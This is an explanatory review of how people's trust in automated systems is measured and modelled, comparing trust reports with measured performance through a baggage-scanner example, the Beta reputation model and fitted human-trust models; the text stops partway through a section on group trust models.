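# Estimating how well an AI system performs: people's trust judgements compared with measured performance

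## Trust, performance and the two kinds of model

People who work with automated systems have to judge how often those systems make mistakes. Researchers either model the people to estimate that judgement or use the system's record to calculate what judgement the evidence supports. For example, an operator at a baggage scanner works with a decision aid, a program that marks each X-ray image as safe or suspect. Asked how likely the aid is to be right about the next bag, the operator says about 50%. A logging program has recorded every mark the aid made on the same bags the operator saw, along with what a hand search of each bag later found. It counts 800 correct marks out of 1,000 and calculates an 80% chance.

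A trust report is a person's rating of how far they trust a system or how likely they think it is to succeed. Measured performance is the share of tasks the system gets right, once someone has checked the results. Researchers who want to explain trust reports fit a descriptive trust model to what people report or do, and the model estimates the trust those people actually have. A prescriptive trust model uses the system's record of successes and failures to estimate the trust that a rational observer of the record would have, so it can be computed without asking people how much they trust the system.

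Any such model can be tested on whether it predicts people's trust and on whether it predicts the system's success, and the literature often merges these tests. A model that exactly reproduced the operator's one-in-two estimate would predict people's trust perfectly but be far off on how often the aid succeeds.

The terms "descriptive" and "prescriptive" come from Peter-Paul van Maanen and colleagues, who used them together in an experiment with unmanned aerial vehicles. *Adaptive Support for Human-Computer Teams* (van Maanen, 2010) sets out the underlying design. The descriptive model uses data about the task environment and behavioural data, such as mouse movements, eye-tracking or questionnaire answers. The prescriptive model uses only the environmental data. A support system compares the two outputs, and if the operator's estimated state differs enough from the prescribed one, it gives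 advice or takes over part of the work. Van Maanen can check the descriptive model's predictions of behaviour against what operators do, but cannot observe the trust that the model infers behind that behaviour.

Roboticists distinguish natural trust, which a human has, from artificial trust, which a machine computes. *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on both. These terms match van Maanen's only loosely, since the agent that a robot assesses may well be its human partner. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) separates trust, an attitude of the person who trusts, from trustworthiness, a property of the thing that person trusts. It also takes from philosophy a distinction between justified trust, which rests on good evidence, and well-grounded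 trust, which matches what the system can really do. A prescriptive model estimates trustworthiness, and it can be wrong even when the trust it yields is justified. For example, if somebody had forged the baggage log, a model computed from it might yield justified trust that was not well-grounded.

### Trust and reliance

The standard definition of trust comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which calls it "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Reliance means using or following a system's output. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about the system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but not have time to switch it on.

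People can also rely on a system more than their stated trust would suggest. In the interviews behind *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students rated human experts above AI systems as sources of knowledge but turned to the AI more, because social barriers made the experts harder to approach. Baltes and colleagues point to software developers who distrust the accuracy of AI assistants but adopt them anyway. They criticise the habit in software research of treating the acceptance rate for generated code as a measure of trust. That rate also depends on time pressure, the type of task and the consequences of an error. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (2023) reports that trust ratings and reliance generally rise together, but that the strength of the link varies widely. A descriptive model fitted to reliance may therefore differ from one fitted to trust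 reports, even for the same people.

### Calibration, discrimination and error

The word "calibration" has three meanings in this literature. Engineers calibrate a model by adjusting its parameters until its output matches data. Van Maanen calls this parameter tuning, but "fitting" is clearer. Lee and See use calibration for the match between a person's trust and a system's capabilities. Trust that exceeds those capabilities is over-trust, and trust that falls short of them is under-trust, which they call distrust. Forecasters use the word more narrowly, to mean that events given a probability of 0.8 should happen 80 per cent of the time. Lee and See's sense reduces to the forecasters' sense only when people express their trust as a probability of success. Fitting is separate from both, since a model closely fitted to badly calibrated people will reproduce their bad calibration.

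Estimates can also be well calibrated when they are based on very little information. Suppose the aid marks ten more bags, getting all six sparsely packed ones right and two of the four crammed ones. Before each mark, the operator gives a probability that the aid will be right. The logging program gives the aid's overall success rate, and a version that tallies sparse and crammed bags separately gives the aid's success rate for that kind of bag.

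| Bags | Aid's mark | Operator | Overall tally | Split tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6, sparse | right | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 7–8, crammed | right | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 9–10, crammed | wrong | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Mean estimate | 0.8 right | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mean absolute error | | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Brier score | | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

The overall tally is perfectly calibrated, because it gives 0.8 every time and the aid is right on eight bags in ten. But it is useless for deciding which bags to search by hand because it lacks discrimination, which means giving higher estimates to tasks on which the system succeeds than to tasks on which it fails. The operator's estimates show discrimination but are poorly calibrated. They drop by 0.5 when a crammed bag arrives, as the split tally's do, but they are 0.3 too low throughout. In practice, ten cases would be far too few to establish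 any of this. Lee and See use a related concept, resolution, to describe how finely a person's trust separates different levels of capability.

The mean absolute error is the average distance between estimate and outcome, counting a correct mark as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The Brier score averages the squares of those distances. Lower is better for both, but they favour different forecasts. If the true chance of success is *p* and the forecaster gives *q*, the expected absolute error is *p* + *q*(1 − 2*p*). For any *p* above one half, this shrinks as *q* grows, so the forecaster does best by claiming certainty. The expected squared error is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. A forecaster who gave 1.0 for all ten bags would have a mean absolute error of 0.20, the same as the split tally, but a Brier score of 0.20, twice the split tally's.

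The same formula shows where each loss comes from. The split tally's loss of 0.10 comes from the remaining uncertainty about crammed bags. The operator's loss is 0.09 higher than that, which is the square of the constant shortfall of 0.3. The overall tally's is 0.06 higher than the split tally's because it treats all bags alike. The operator therefore scores worse than the overall tally despite being able to tell the bags apart, and a single error score would not show why.

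Mean absolute error is suited to comparing two numbers on the same scale, such as a model's output and a person's trust report. A descriptive model that gave 0.7 for sparse bags and 0.2 for crammed ones would have zero error against this operator's trust reports, but it would have the worst Brier score in the table when scored against the aid's results.

### How researchers measure trust

Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, sort trust measures into self-report, behaviour and physiology. Self-report is the most common type, and its most widely used questionnaire is a twelve-item one that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate statements such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system" from 1 to 7. Researchers usually reverse the ratings of the negative items, then average all the ratings into one trust score.

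Researchers disagree about whether trust and distrust can be combined into a single score. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) showed 1,485 people two videos each, one of a chatbot and one of an automated car. One system performed flawlessly and the other failed badly. People's answers did not vary as if a single underlying quantity drove them. A model with two factors, trust and distrust, fitted better, though one of its fit indices still missed the researchers' threshold (an approximation error of 0.103, against a limit of 0.06). Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70, whereas Jian and colleagues had found about −0.95. Scharowski and colleagues advise scoring the two separately.

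McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, gave 540 people written scenarios and also found two factors, but judged the full scale a valid measure of trust because its items correlate so strongly. Both teams concede that the second factor may come only from the negative wording of some items. The teams therefore disagree mostly about scoring, and the data do not yet settle the question. McGrath and colleagues also cut the scale to three items (confidence, reliability and trust), short enough to repeat during a task. Scores on both versions predicted people's intentions to follow the system, but the studies did not observe whether people followed it. A newer questionnaire for generative AI, in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), divides trust into affective trust, benevolence and integrity, perceived risk, and competence trust,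 which is the only one of the four dimensions close to an expectation of success.

The trust scale is a bigger obstacle to comparing trust with performance than the number of factors. The flawless chatbot in Scharowski and colleagues' videos received an average trust score of 4.57 out of 7. Nobody can say whether that is under-trust, because no point on the scale means "right every time". Converting 4.57 to a scale from 0 to 1 gives about 0.6, but the result is not a probability. The contrasts in these validation studies are also very coarse. The failing chatbot said, for example, that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and a questionnaire that detects errors like this may not detect a fall in accuracy from 90 to 80 per cent. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) criticises much empirical work for still measuring trust as one global self-report, although calibration is a relation between trust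 and capability.

The answer to a single question is easier to compare with a success rate, provided the question asks for a probability, such as how likely the aid is to be right about this bag. Specialists in psychological measurement have good reason to be wary of single questions, because one question captures a complex attitude poorly and researchers tend to invent a new one for each study. But their concern is about measuring trust in the full sense. To check someone's expectation against results, researchers can use one probability per task, which twelve ratings of deceptiveness and integrity don't provide.

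Behavioural measures don't require asking people how much they trust a system. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of people who receive advice from an AI system. Some of these count how often people agree with the advice, or how often they switch to it after first deciding for themselves. Neither count shows whether following the advice was wise. Measures of over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice) take the system's measured performance into account, but they don't distinguish relying on the advice from merely agreeing with it. An operator who would have called the bag safe anyway has not relied on an aid that agrees. For that reason, 20 of the 22 studies asked for a decision before showing the advice. Researchers can then measure discrimination through behaviour by counting how often people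 who were initially wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who were initially right rejected wrong advice.

How often people rely on an AI system does not measure their attitude towards it. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026) notes that two people may both decide to rely on a system when only one of them thinks highly of it. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers nonetheless measure trust calibration and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, by varying a system's quality and counting how often people follow it.

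### Why difficulty matters

There are at least three ways to establish how difficult a task is. People can rate it, an experimenter can set it (by cramming the bags), or an analyst can infer it from how often the system fails. These methods can give different results. A sparse bag looks easy to the operator, but the aid may fail on it if the bag holds an object unlike anything in the aid's training images. If difficulty is inferred from failures and "hard" means "the aid failed here", then the finding that the aid does worse on hard tasks is true by definition. To avoid this, the failures that define difficulty have to come from different tasks, or different systems, than those under prediction.

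Raees and Papangelis found that studies of reliance often leave out task difficulty, although it affects how people behave. People who lack expertise in a task tend to rely more on AI advice as the task becomes more complex, when the advice may well be worse. They lack what Lee and See call functional specificity, which is trust that follows the capabilities of particular functions rather than those of the system as a whole. Scharowski and colleagues give the example of a user who trusts a chatbot's scientific references after seeing it write excellent poems.

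Prescriptive estimates can make the same mistake. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that keeps running estimates of the user's trust and the system's trustworthiness, and tried it on 15 people doing hiring, financial and legal tasks. The trustworthiness estimate started at 0.925, the underlying language model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. As a result, the program classed all 15 participants as under-trusting before the chatbot had answered any questions. One participant in the legal group, for example, began with an estimated trust of 0.658. But a general test score does not show that a user should put the chance of a sound legal analysis at 92.5 per cent, and Ding and colleagues list the starting value among the design's faults. Later updates did not correct it, because they were based on an observer's judgements of events in the session, not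 on checks of the chatbot's answers.

An average success rate applies only to the mix of tasks it was measured on. The baggage aid's 0.8 was measured when six bags in ten were sparse. In the holiday season, with two in ten sparse, the same aid would be right on 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 of the bags. The overall tally would stay at 0.8 until enough new failures had accumulated, while the split tally would still be right about each kind of bag. The operator's average estimate would fall from 0.5 to 0.3, the same drop of 0.2 as in the aid's success rate, and would still be too low.

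## Models that compute trust from a performance record

The simplest prescriptive model sets trust equal to a success rate. In an early formal version, van Maanen compares an agent's actions with those of an infallible agent and defines trust as the share of steps on which the two agree. If they agree on two steps out of four, trust is 0.5. Each value applies to one agent, one task and one moment, so the same program can have different values for different tasks.

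A raw success rate works badly when the record is short. After a single correct mark, the baggage aid would have a rate of 100 per cent, although one mark is weak evidence that it never fails. Before the first mark, it would have no rate. The Beta model deals with both problems by treating the success rate as unknown and using the record to calculate how probable each possible rate is.

### Deriving the Beta model

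Suppose the aid has the same unknown probability *p* of success on every task, and that the result of one task does not affect the next. The chance of one particular sequence with *s* successes and *f* failures is *p*ˢ(1 − *p*)ᶠ. For seven successes and one failure, this is 0.042 if *p* is 0.8 and 0.004 if *p* is 0.5, so the sequence is about eleven times as likely if *p* is 0.8.

The observer also needs a prior, which is a weighting of the possible values of *p* before any results come in. A uniform prior gives every value between 0 and 1 the same weight. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the chance of the observed record and rescales the result so that the total probability is 1. With a uniform prior this gives the curve

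*p*ˢ(1 − *p*)ᶠ × (*s* + *f* + 1)! / (*s*! *f*!),

which statisticians call the Beta distribution with parameters *s* + 1 and *f* + 1. Trust is the average value of *p* under this curve. To find it, multiply the curve by *p* and integrate from 0 to 1. The integral of *p*ˢ⁺¹(1 − *p*)ᶠ is (*s* + 1)! *f*! / (*s* + *f* + 2)!, and most of the factorials cancel, leaving

trust = (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2).

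This average is also the probability that the next task succeeds, and no other forecast has a lower expected Brier score.

The formula goes back to Laplace. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, applied it to online marketplaces, where buyers have to judge sellers they have never met. In their example, seven good outcomes and one bad one give (7 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.8. This is the mean of the beta distribution, though they call it the most likely value. The most likely value is 7/8, the raw success rate, because the distribution peaks there.

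The curve also shows that eight tasks leave *p* very uncertain, with a 95 per cent probability that it lies between 0.52 and 0.97. The baggage aid's record of 800 correct marks out of 1,000 gives almost the same estimate, 0.80, but a much narrower interval of 0.77 to 0.82. Reporting only the estimates would hide this difference.

Each new success adds one to *s* and each new failure adds one to *f*, regardless of order. Jøsang and Ismail also allow fractions, so a partly satisfactory transaction can add 0.5 to each count. Fractions suit tasks where some errors are worse than others. In one of van Maanen's experiments, participants viewed areas from the air and chose whether to attack, help or leave alone each one. Attacking an area that needed help lost them a full point, while leaving it alone lost them half a point. With partial credit, the model's output is an expected score rather than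 a probability of success.

### Choosing the prior

A uniform prior has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Other priors add different numbers of each. If a prior adds *a* successes and *b* failures to a record of *s* successes and *f* failures, the estimate becomes (*s* + *a*) / (*s* + *f* + *a* + *b*).

Van Maanen used a prior of one success and two failures for a task in which people and a decision aid predicted which of three buttons was correct. The starting estimate was therefore 1/3, the success rate of guessing. After two correct predictions, the estimate is 0.60 with this prior and 0.75 with the uniform prior. After 70 correct predictions out of 100, the estimates are 0.69 and 0.70, so the choice of prior hardly matters.

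A prior can also carry much more weight than two or three imaginary tasks. Ding and colleagues set their chatbot's initial trustworthiness at 0.925 based on its score on a general test. In a Beta model, that starting value would also need a weight. Suppose the chatbot then gets five out of ten legal questions right. The estimate falls to 0.57 if the test score counts as two imaginary tasks, but only to 0.89 if it counts as 100. The right weight depends on how closely the test resembles legal work, and the ten answers alone are little help in judging that.

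### Letting old evidence fade

A long record may describe a system that has since changed. Jøsang and Ismail therefore multiply the old counts by a factor λ, between 0 and 1, before adding each new result, and van Maanen adopted the same method. Old results keep their full weight when λ = 1, but when λ = 0.95, a result has 60% of its original weight after ten further tasks and 8% after fifty.

Suppose the baggage aid has marked 800 of 1,000 bags correctly when a faulty update lowers its success rate from 0.8 to 0.5. On average, the estimate from the full count falls to 0.6 after about 2,000 more bags. The estimate from a count with λ = 0.95 falls to 0.6 after about 20.

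But fading makes the estimate less precise, because the faded counts never add up to more than 1 / (1 − λ) tasks, or 20 for λ = 0.95, however long the record. If the aid keeps its success rate of 0.8, the faded counts settle around 16 successes and 4 failures. They give an estimate of 17/22, or 0.77, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.58 to 0.92. The interval from the full record is about one-seventh as wide. The faded estimate is also too low on average, because the two imaginary tasks in the prior never fade and keep pulling it towards 0.5.

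Jøsang and Ismail likewise found in their simulations that a lower λ makes ratings settle sooner but at less extreme values. At λ = 0 only the latest result counts, so the estimate is 2/3 after a success and 1/3 after a failure. They suggest choosing λ according to how quickly one expects the system to change. If the system never changes, fading older results discards useful evidence with no benefit.

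The Beta model is one of many possible rules for turning experience into trust. *Formal Analysis of Models for the Dynamics of Trust Based on Experiences* (Jonker and Treur, 1999) studies such rules in general. Some use the whole history of good and bad experiences, while others use only the current trust value and the latest experience. In a simple rule of the second kind, the new trust value is 95 per cent of the old value plus 5 per cent of the latest result, which counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Trust of 0.80 then rises to 0.81 after a success and falls to 0.76 after a failure, regardless of whether the 0.80 was based on eight tasks or a thousand.

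Updating the Beta model's estimate requires the numbers of successes and failures, not just the current trust value. After seven successes in eight tasks, one more failure lowers the estimate from 0.80 to 0.73. After 800 successes in 1,000 tasks, one more failure lowers it by less than 0.001. With a discount factor, this difference eventually disappears, because the total weight of the evidence stops growing and each new result moves the estimate by a similar amount.

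These equations can serve in either descriptive or prescriptive trust models. Van Maanen later turned a rule like the 95 per cent one into a descriptive model by fitting it to operators' behaviour. *Human Experiments in Trust Dynamics* (Jonker, Schalken and colleagues, 2004) tested on 238 people whether trust changes in several of the ways that formal models propose. If all of those people had reacted too strongly to failures, a descriptive model would have needed to reproduce the overreaction, but a prescriptive model would not have needed any change.

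### What "rational" assumes

In the Beta model, being rational means little more than applying Bayes' rule correctly to the record. The resulting estimate predicts future performance well only if somebody has checked the outcomes, the system is stable, and past tasks resemble future ones.

In the laboratory button task, the screen showed the correct answer after every prediction, but Van Maanen warns that feedback in real settings is often late, inaccurate or incomplete. Incomplete feedback distorts the estimate most when the system's own output determines which results people check. Suppose staff search only the bags that the aid marks as suspect. Out of 1,000 bags, it marks 100 as suspect, 60 of them correctly, and 900 as safe, 890 correctly. The aid is right 95 per cent of the time, but the record covers only the 100 searched bags and yields an estimate of 0.60. Random mistakes in checking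 also distort the estimate. If the checkers misjudge one result in twenty, an aid that is right 90 per cent of the time will appear to be right 86 per cent of the time, and a longer record will not correct the error.

Jøsang and Ismail reduce the weight of feedback from people who themselves have poor or short records. Under their formula, a favourable report counts as 0.63 of a success if the reporter has five good ratings and no bad ones, but only 0.29 if the reporter has three good and three bad. This limits the influence of unreliable reporters but cannot correct their errors, and a group of dishonest reporters can raise one another's standing.

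Stability means that *p* stays the same from task to task. A discount factor helps when the system drifts, but if a company replaces the software overnight, it would make more sense to start a new count and use the old record, at most, as a prior. Results also have to be independent. Ten scans of the same bag are not ten independent results, and an interval calculated as if they were would be much too narrow.

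Jøsang and Ismail describe a fraud that shows what can happen when future tasks do not resemble past ones. Three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805, but the buyer became suspicious and the sale fell through. Two of the men had good ratings, which they had earned by praising each other and by making honest sales beforehand. The praise was false evidence, and the honest sales were evidence about a different kind of transaction. Fifty honest sales would give a seller an estimate of 51/52, or 0.98, but that estimate is little help in predicting what the seller will do when a single lie could earn six figures.

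### When the next tasks are harder

This assumption can fail even when nobody cheats. Suppose a system succeeds on 90 per cent of easy tasks and 50 per cent of hard ones, and its record covers 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones. If the results match those rates exactly, the record contains 72 + 10 = 82 successes. The Beta model can pool all the tasks or count each difficulty level separately.

| Tasks counted | Successes | Estimate | 95% interval |
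|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82 of 100 | 0.81 | 0.73–0.88 |
| Easy only | 72 of 80 | 0.89 | 0.81–0.95 |
| Hard only | 10 of 20 | 0.50 | 0.30–0.70 |

The combined estimate is (82 + 1) / 102, or about 0.81. If the next 100 tasks are all hard, an observer who uses this estimate will expect about 81 successes and see about 50. Even the lower end of the interval is far above 0.50, because the interval covers only the uncertainty that comes from having 100 results and assumes that the mix of tasks stays the same. With 8,200 successes in 10,000 tasks, the interval would shrink to between 0.81 and 0.83, and the observer would be more confident in an estimate that was just as wrong for hard tasks.

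An error of this size can change what people should do. Van Maanen describes a rational decision maker as one who accepts help only when it raises the chance of reaching the goal. Suppose an operator working alone gets 70 per cent of the hard tasks right. The combined estimate for the system is above 70 per cent, so the operator would defer to the system and get about 50 of the next 100 hard tasks right instead of 70. The separate estimate for hard tasks is below 70 per cent, so an operator who used it would work alone.

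That count comes from only 20 trials, though, and its interval runs from 0.30 to 0.70. The operator's 70 per cent is at the upper edge, so the evidence for working alone is good but not overwhelming. Narrowing the interval to about 0.1 on either side of the estimate would take more than 90 hard tasks. If only one task in five is hard, the system would have to do more than 450 tasks in total.

A discount factor is a poor substitute for separate counts of results on easy and hard tasks. In a long run of hard tasks, a discounted estimate falls only after the first failures, just as it would if the system had got worse. In van Maanen's experiment with aerial images, the decision aid was right on about 80 per cent of areas in the easy first half and 70 per cent in the hard second half. A Beta model without discounting would have given an estimate of about 0.79 at the start of the hard half, but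 the aid was right only 65 per cent of the time in the first part of that half. Discounting with λ = 0.95 would not have lowered the estimate at the changeover, because the aid had done best towards the end of the easy half. Discounting is even less useful when easy and hard tasks alternate, because the estimate fluctuates without showing whether the next task will be easy or hard.

Separate counts can handle any mix of tasks, as the split tally did for the baggage aid, but finer sorting leaves fewer results in each class. Sorting bags by fullness, material, scanner and image blur, with two options for each, creates 16 classes. A record of 100 bags then has an average of about six per class, so the prior strongly affects every estimate. One way to avoid this is to place tasks on a continuous scale of difficulty, so that results at one level inform estimates at nearby levels, as the capability-interval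 model does in robotics and item response theory does in testing.

All of these methods require someone to judge a task's difficulty before its result is known. An observer who learns only from the system's failure that a task was hard cannot choose the right estimate in advance.

### Does a record only describe the past?

One might object that the Beta model is also descriptive, since it summarises what a system has done. Calling its result "prescriptive" would then overstate the authority of a summary of past results. The arithmetic seems to support this objection for long records, because the raw success rate in the example is 0.82 and the supposedly rational trust is 0.81.

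The success rate to date describes past results, however, while the Beta estimate forecasts the next one, and the two are far apart in short records. After two successes in two tasks, the success rate is 100 per cent, but the Beta estimate for the third task is 0.75. Later results can show that forecasts of this kind are badly calibrated. The forecast also applies only if the next task belongs to the same class as the tasks in the count. Under the model, trust should be 0.50 for hard tasks and 0.89 for easy ones. For a kind of task that the record does not cover, the model offers only the prior. Van Maanen's early formal version allows for this by tying each trust value to a particular task.

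This reply is sound, but it makes the choice of class very important, and the record does not determine that choice. The next bag may be crammed, scanned on a Monday and full of electronics, and each description puts it in a different class, possibly with a different success rate. Two observers could apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same log and still disagree because they sorted the bags differently, chose different priors or discounted old results at different rates. "The trust a rational observer would have" is therefore a single number only after someone has made those choices. The choices can be tested, since a better way of sorting tasks should give better forecasts on bags that were not in the log.

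A person may also know things that the record leaves out. An operator who has just seen coffee spill into the scanner has good reason to trust the next mark less, even though the counts in the record have not changed. If that operator reports lower trust than the model calculates, the difference is not evidence of under-trust. Van Maanen tested a Beta-based decision aid against human operators and expected people to make better decisions than the program in some cases, partly because they know more about the reasons for their own performance.

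## Models fitted to people's reports of trust

Researchers fit a descriptive model of trust to the ratings people give, or the decisions they make, while watching a system succeed and fail. If an operator trusts a scanner less after seeing coffee spill into it, the model has to reproduce the lower rating, whether or not the scanner's record justifies it.

### Lee and Moray's time-series model

In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray published a model based on a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants ran two pumps and a heater, and could control each by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) report in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* that participants completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each one. Faults in a pump began on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell sharply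 after each fault.

Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give the fitted equation. Multiplied out, it is

trust now = 0.570 × previous trust + 0.062 × performance now − 0.013 × previous performance − 0.740 × fault now + 0.296 × previous fault.

Performance is the combined result of the operator and the automation, expressed as a percentage of the best possible result. The fault term is 0 when the pump works and rises from 1 to 4 as the pump deviates further from the operator's setting. A value of 4 means a deviation of about 35 per cent.

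If performance stays at 80 per cent without faults, trust settles at 9.1. A fault of size 4 that lasts one trial and leaves performance unchanged lowers trust to 6.2. Trust then recovers to 8.6 on the next trial and 8.8 on the one after. If the fault persists, trust settles at 5.0. The equation therefore predicts that people lose trust in a faulty pump even when they keep production up. It also has no upper limit, so a steady 90 per cent performance gives a trust of 10.3 out of 10.

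Moray told Raeth and Reising that adding results from two or three trials back did not improve the fit. Older trials still have some effect through previous trust, but that effect shrinks by 43 per cent with every trial.

The way Lee and Moray asked for ratings may have strengthened the link between trust and performance. Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024) report in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* that Lee and Moray instructed participants to assess the plant's performance by its predictability and dependability, and by their faith and trust in it. People who follow such instructions may leave out other reasons for trusting or distrusting a machine.

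Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, used a similar model to predict when operators would switch on the automatic controllers. Trust, self-confidence in manual control and individual biases together accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variance in the use of the three controllers. These figures measure how well the model predicts reliance, so they don't show how well the 1992 equation predicts trust ratings.

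Raeth and Reising adapted the equation to combat pilots by adding a danger term and a longer memory. They ran it on an imaginary bombing mission and got detailed trust curves for experienced and inexperienced pilots. They had no pilots' ratings to fit it to, so the curves show only what their assumptions imply.

### Trust relative to the alternatives

Lee and Moray's equation has no term for the other sources of help an operator might use. In a chapter of van Maanen's 2010 thesis, *Validation and Verification of Agent Models for Trust*, Hoogendoorn, Jaffry and van Maanen tested whether trust in one adviser also depends on how the others perform. Eighteen people, working in pairs, did van Maanen's task of deciding whether to attack, help or leave alone each of 98 areas. The participant, the partner and a software agent each proposed an answer. The participant then chose which of the three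 to rely on, and the screen showed the correct answer.

The researchers compared two models. The independent model treats each adviser separately. It updates trust by the 95 per cent rule described earlier, but with a weight fitted to each person in place of the 95 per cent, and it counts a neutral result as 0.5. The relative model keeps separate scores for positive trust and distrust and subtracts one from the other. After a good result, positive trust *T* grows at the rate

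β × [η(1 − *T*) + (1 − η)(τ − 1)*T*(1 − *T*)],

where τ is *T* divided by the average positive trust in all three advisers. The parameter β sets how quickly the person's trust changes, and η sets how far the person judges an adviser on its own results. Distrust follows a matching equation after poor results, and a third parameter makes both scores fade after neutral ones.

Suppose positive trust in the software agent is 0.4, β is 1 and η is 0.25. A good result then raises trust in the agent at a rate of 0.21 if positive trust averages 0.3 across the three advisers, but at less than half that rate, 0.09, if it averages 0.6.

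Each participant did the task twice. For each person, a program tried every parameter setting in steps of 0.01, about a hundred settings for the independent model and a million for the relative one. It kept the setting that reproduced the most choices in one run and used it to predict the choices in the other. The researchers then repeated this with the runs swapped. After they removed one faulty dataset and three outliers, the relative model predicted 80 per cent of choices and the independent model 72 per cent.

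The relative model's extra parameters do not by themselves explain its advantage, because the test used choices that the program had not used for fitting. Random guessing among three advisers would be right a third of the time. A harder test would compare the model with simply predicting the adviser each person had chosen most often, but the chapter does not report this comparison, so it is hard to say how much the equations contribute.

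Choices also give less information about trust than ratings do. Someone whose trust in the three advisers is 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 will make the same choice as someone whose trust is 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. A model can therefore predict every choice correctly and still greatly overestimate or underestimate the person's trust in the chosen adviser.

### Inferring trust from interventions

Asking people to rate their trust interrupts their work. OPTIMo, the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model, estimates a supervisor's trust in a robot between ratings, partly from the moments when the supervisor takes over. In *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, Xu (2016) uses the robot's recent performance to predict how trust should have changed, and the supervisor's interventions and ratings to estimate current trust.

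OPTIMo treats trust as a hidden quantity between 0 and 1 and tracks the probability of each range of values. In a simplified version with only two levels, suppose a supervisor is equally likely to have high or low trust, and takes over in 10 per cent of moments when trust is high and 40 per cent when it is low. If the supervisor takes over now, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 20 per cent, that trust is high. Xu also recorded when the robot's assignment changed, because a supervisor may then take over for reasons unrelated to trust.

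The data came from 21 robotics researchers who supervised a simulated drone as it followed roads, forest paths and coastlines. Each completed ten one-minute sessions and rated their trust after each one. During the sessions, they were prompted every five to ten seconds to report, by pressing a button, whether they had gained trust, lost it or neither. Several participants said they had accidentally pressed the wrong button.

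The ratings depended strongly on who the supervisor was and how often that person intervened. Their link with the robot's failures was weak and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08). But the robot recorded a failure only when it detected no boundary. Following the wrong coastline would not have counted, so the link may be weak partly because failures were poorly measured.

When supervisors repeated the same routes, they intervened about as often as before but gave significantly different trust ratings. Xu concludes that trust changes with experience even when people react to events in the same way.

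In an earlier study, Xu tried one equation for everybody. It predicted changes in trust, on a scale from −1 to 1, with a typical error of 0.19 for people it had not been fitted to. Xu expected 95 per cent of such predictions to fall within 0.37 of the reported change. Because this margin is wide, Xu fitted OPTIMo separately to each supervisor.

### Unequal weights for success and failure

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human–Robot Teaming*, turned the Beta model into a descriptive one by letting successes and failures count differently for each person. If a success adds *u* to the favourable count and a failure adds *v* to the unfavourable one, predicted trust after *s* successes and *f* failures is

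(*a* + *us*) / (*a* + *b* + *us* + *vf*).

The starting counts *a* and *b* represent the person's trust before they see any results. When *u* and *v* both equal 1, this model is the same as the prescriptive model.

If a person weights successes and failures differently, their trust does not converge to the system's success rate, however many results they see. Suppose a system succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks, and a person gives successes a weight of 20 and failures a weight of 50. Their trust then settles at 0.8 × 20 / (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 50), or about 0.62, which is below the success rate of 0.8.

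Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who had steered four simulated drones while the drones looked for threats. The drones were right about 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For each person, the model used the ratings from the first ten trials and one in every ten after that, along with typical parameter values from the other 38 people. Its root mean square error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for OPTIMo.

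OPTIMo was at a disadvantage in this comparison because the dataset had no interventions and Guo and Yang ran OPTIMo without them. They also did not report how well one could predict trust by repeating the person's last rating, which would be a useful benchmark because most participants' trust settled after the early trials. Their own model was more accurate when ratings were more frequent, with an error of 0.059 for a rating every two trials and 0.085 for one every 25.

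Guo and Yang sorted the participants into three types, using each person's average trust and the model's error for that person. "Bayesian decision makers" changed their trust as the model predicts, "oscillators" had trust that swung up and down, and "disbelievers" kept their trust very low. The "oscillator" label therefore partly means that the model fits a person badly, and it does not explain why.

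### Groups of people and recent fits

Models for groups can work with fewer ratings from each person. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) had 51 participants supervise a simulated swarm of robots searching for 30 survivors. Participants chose how widely the robots spread out. A wide formation searched faster but was less likely to confirm a survivor. Participants reported changes in their trust in steps of five percentage points, and the simulation paused if 45 seconds passed without a report.

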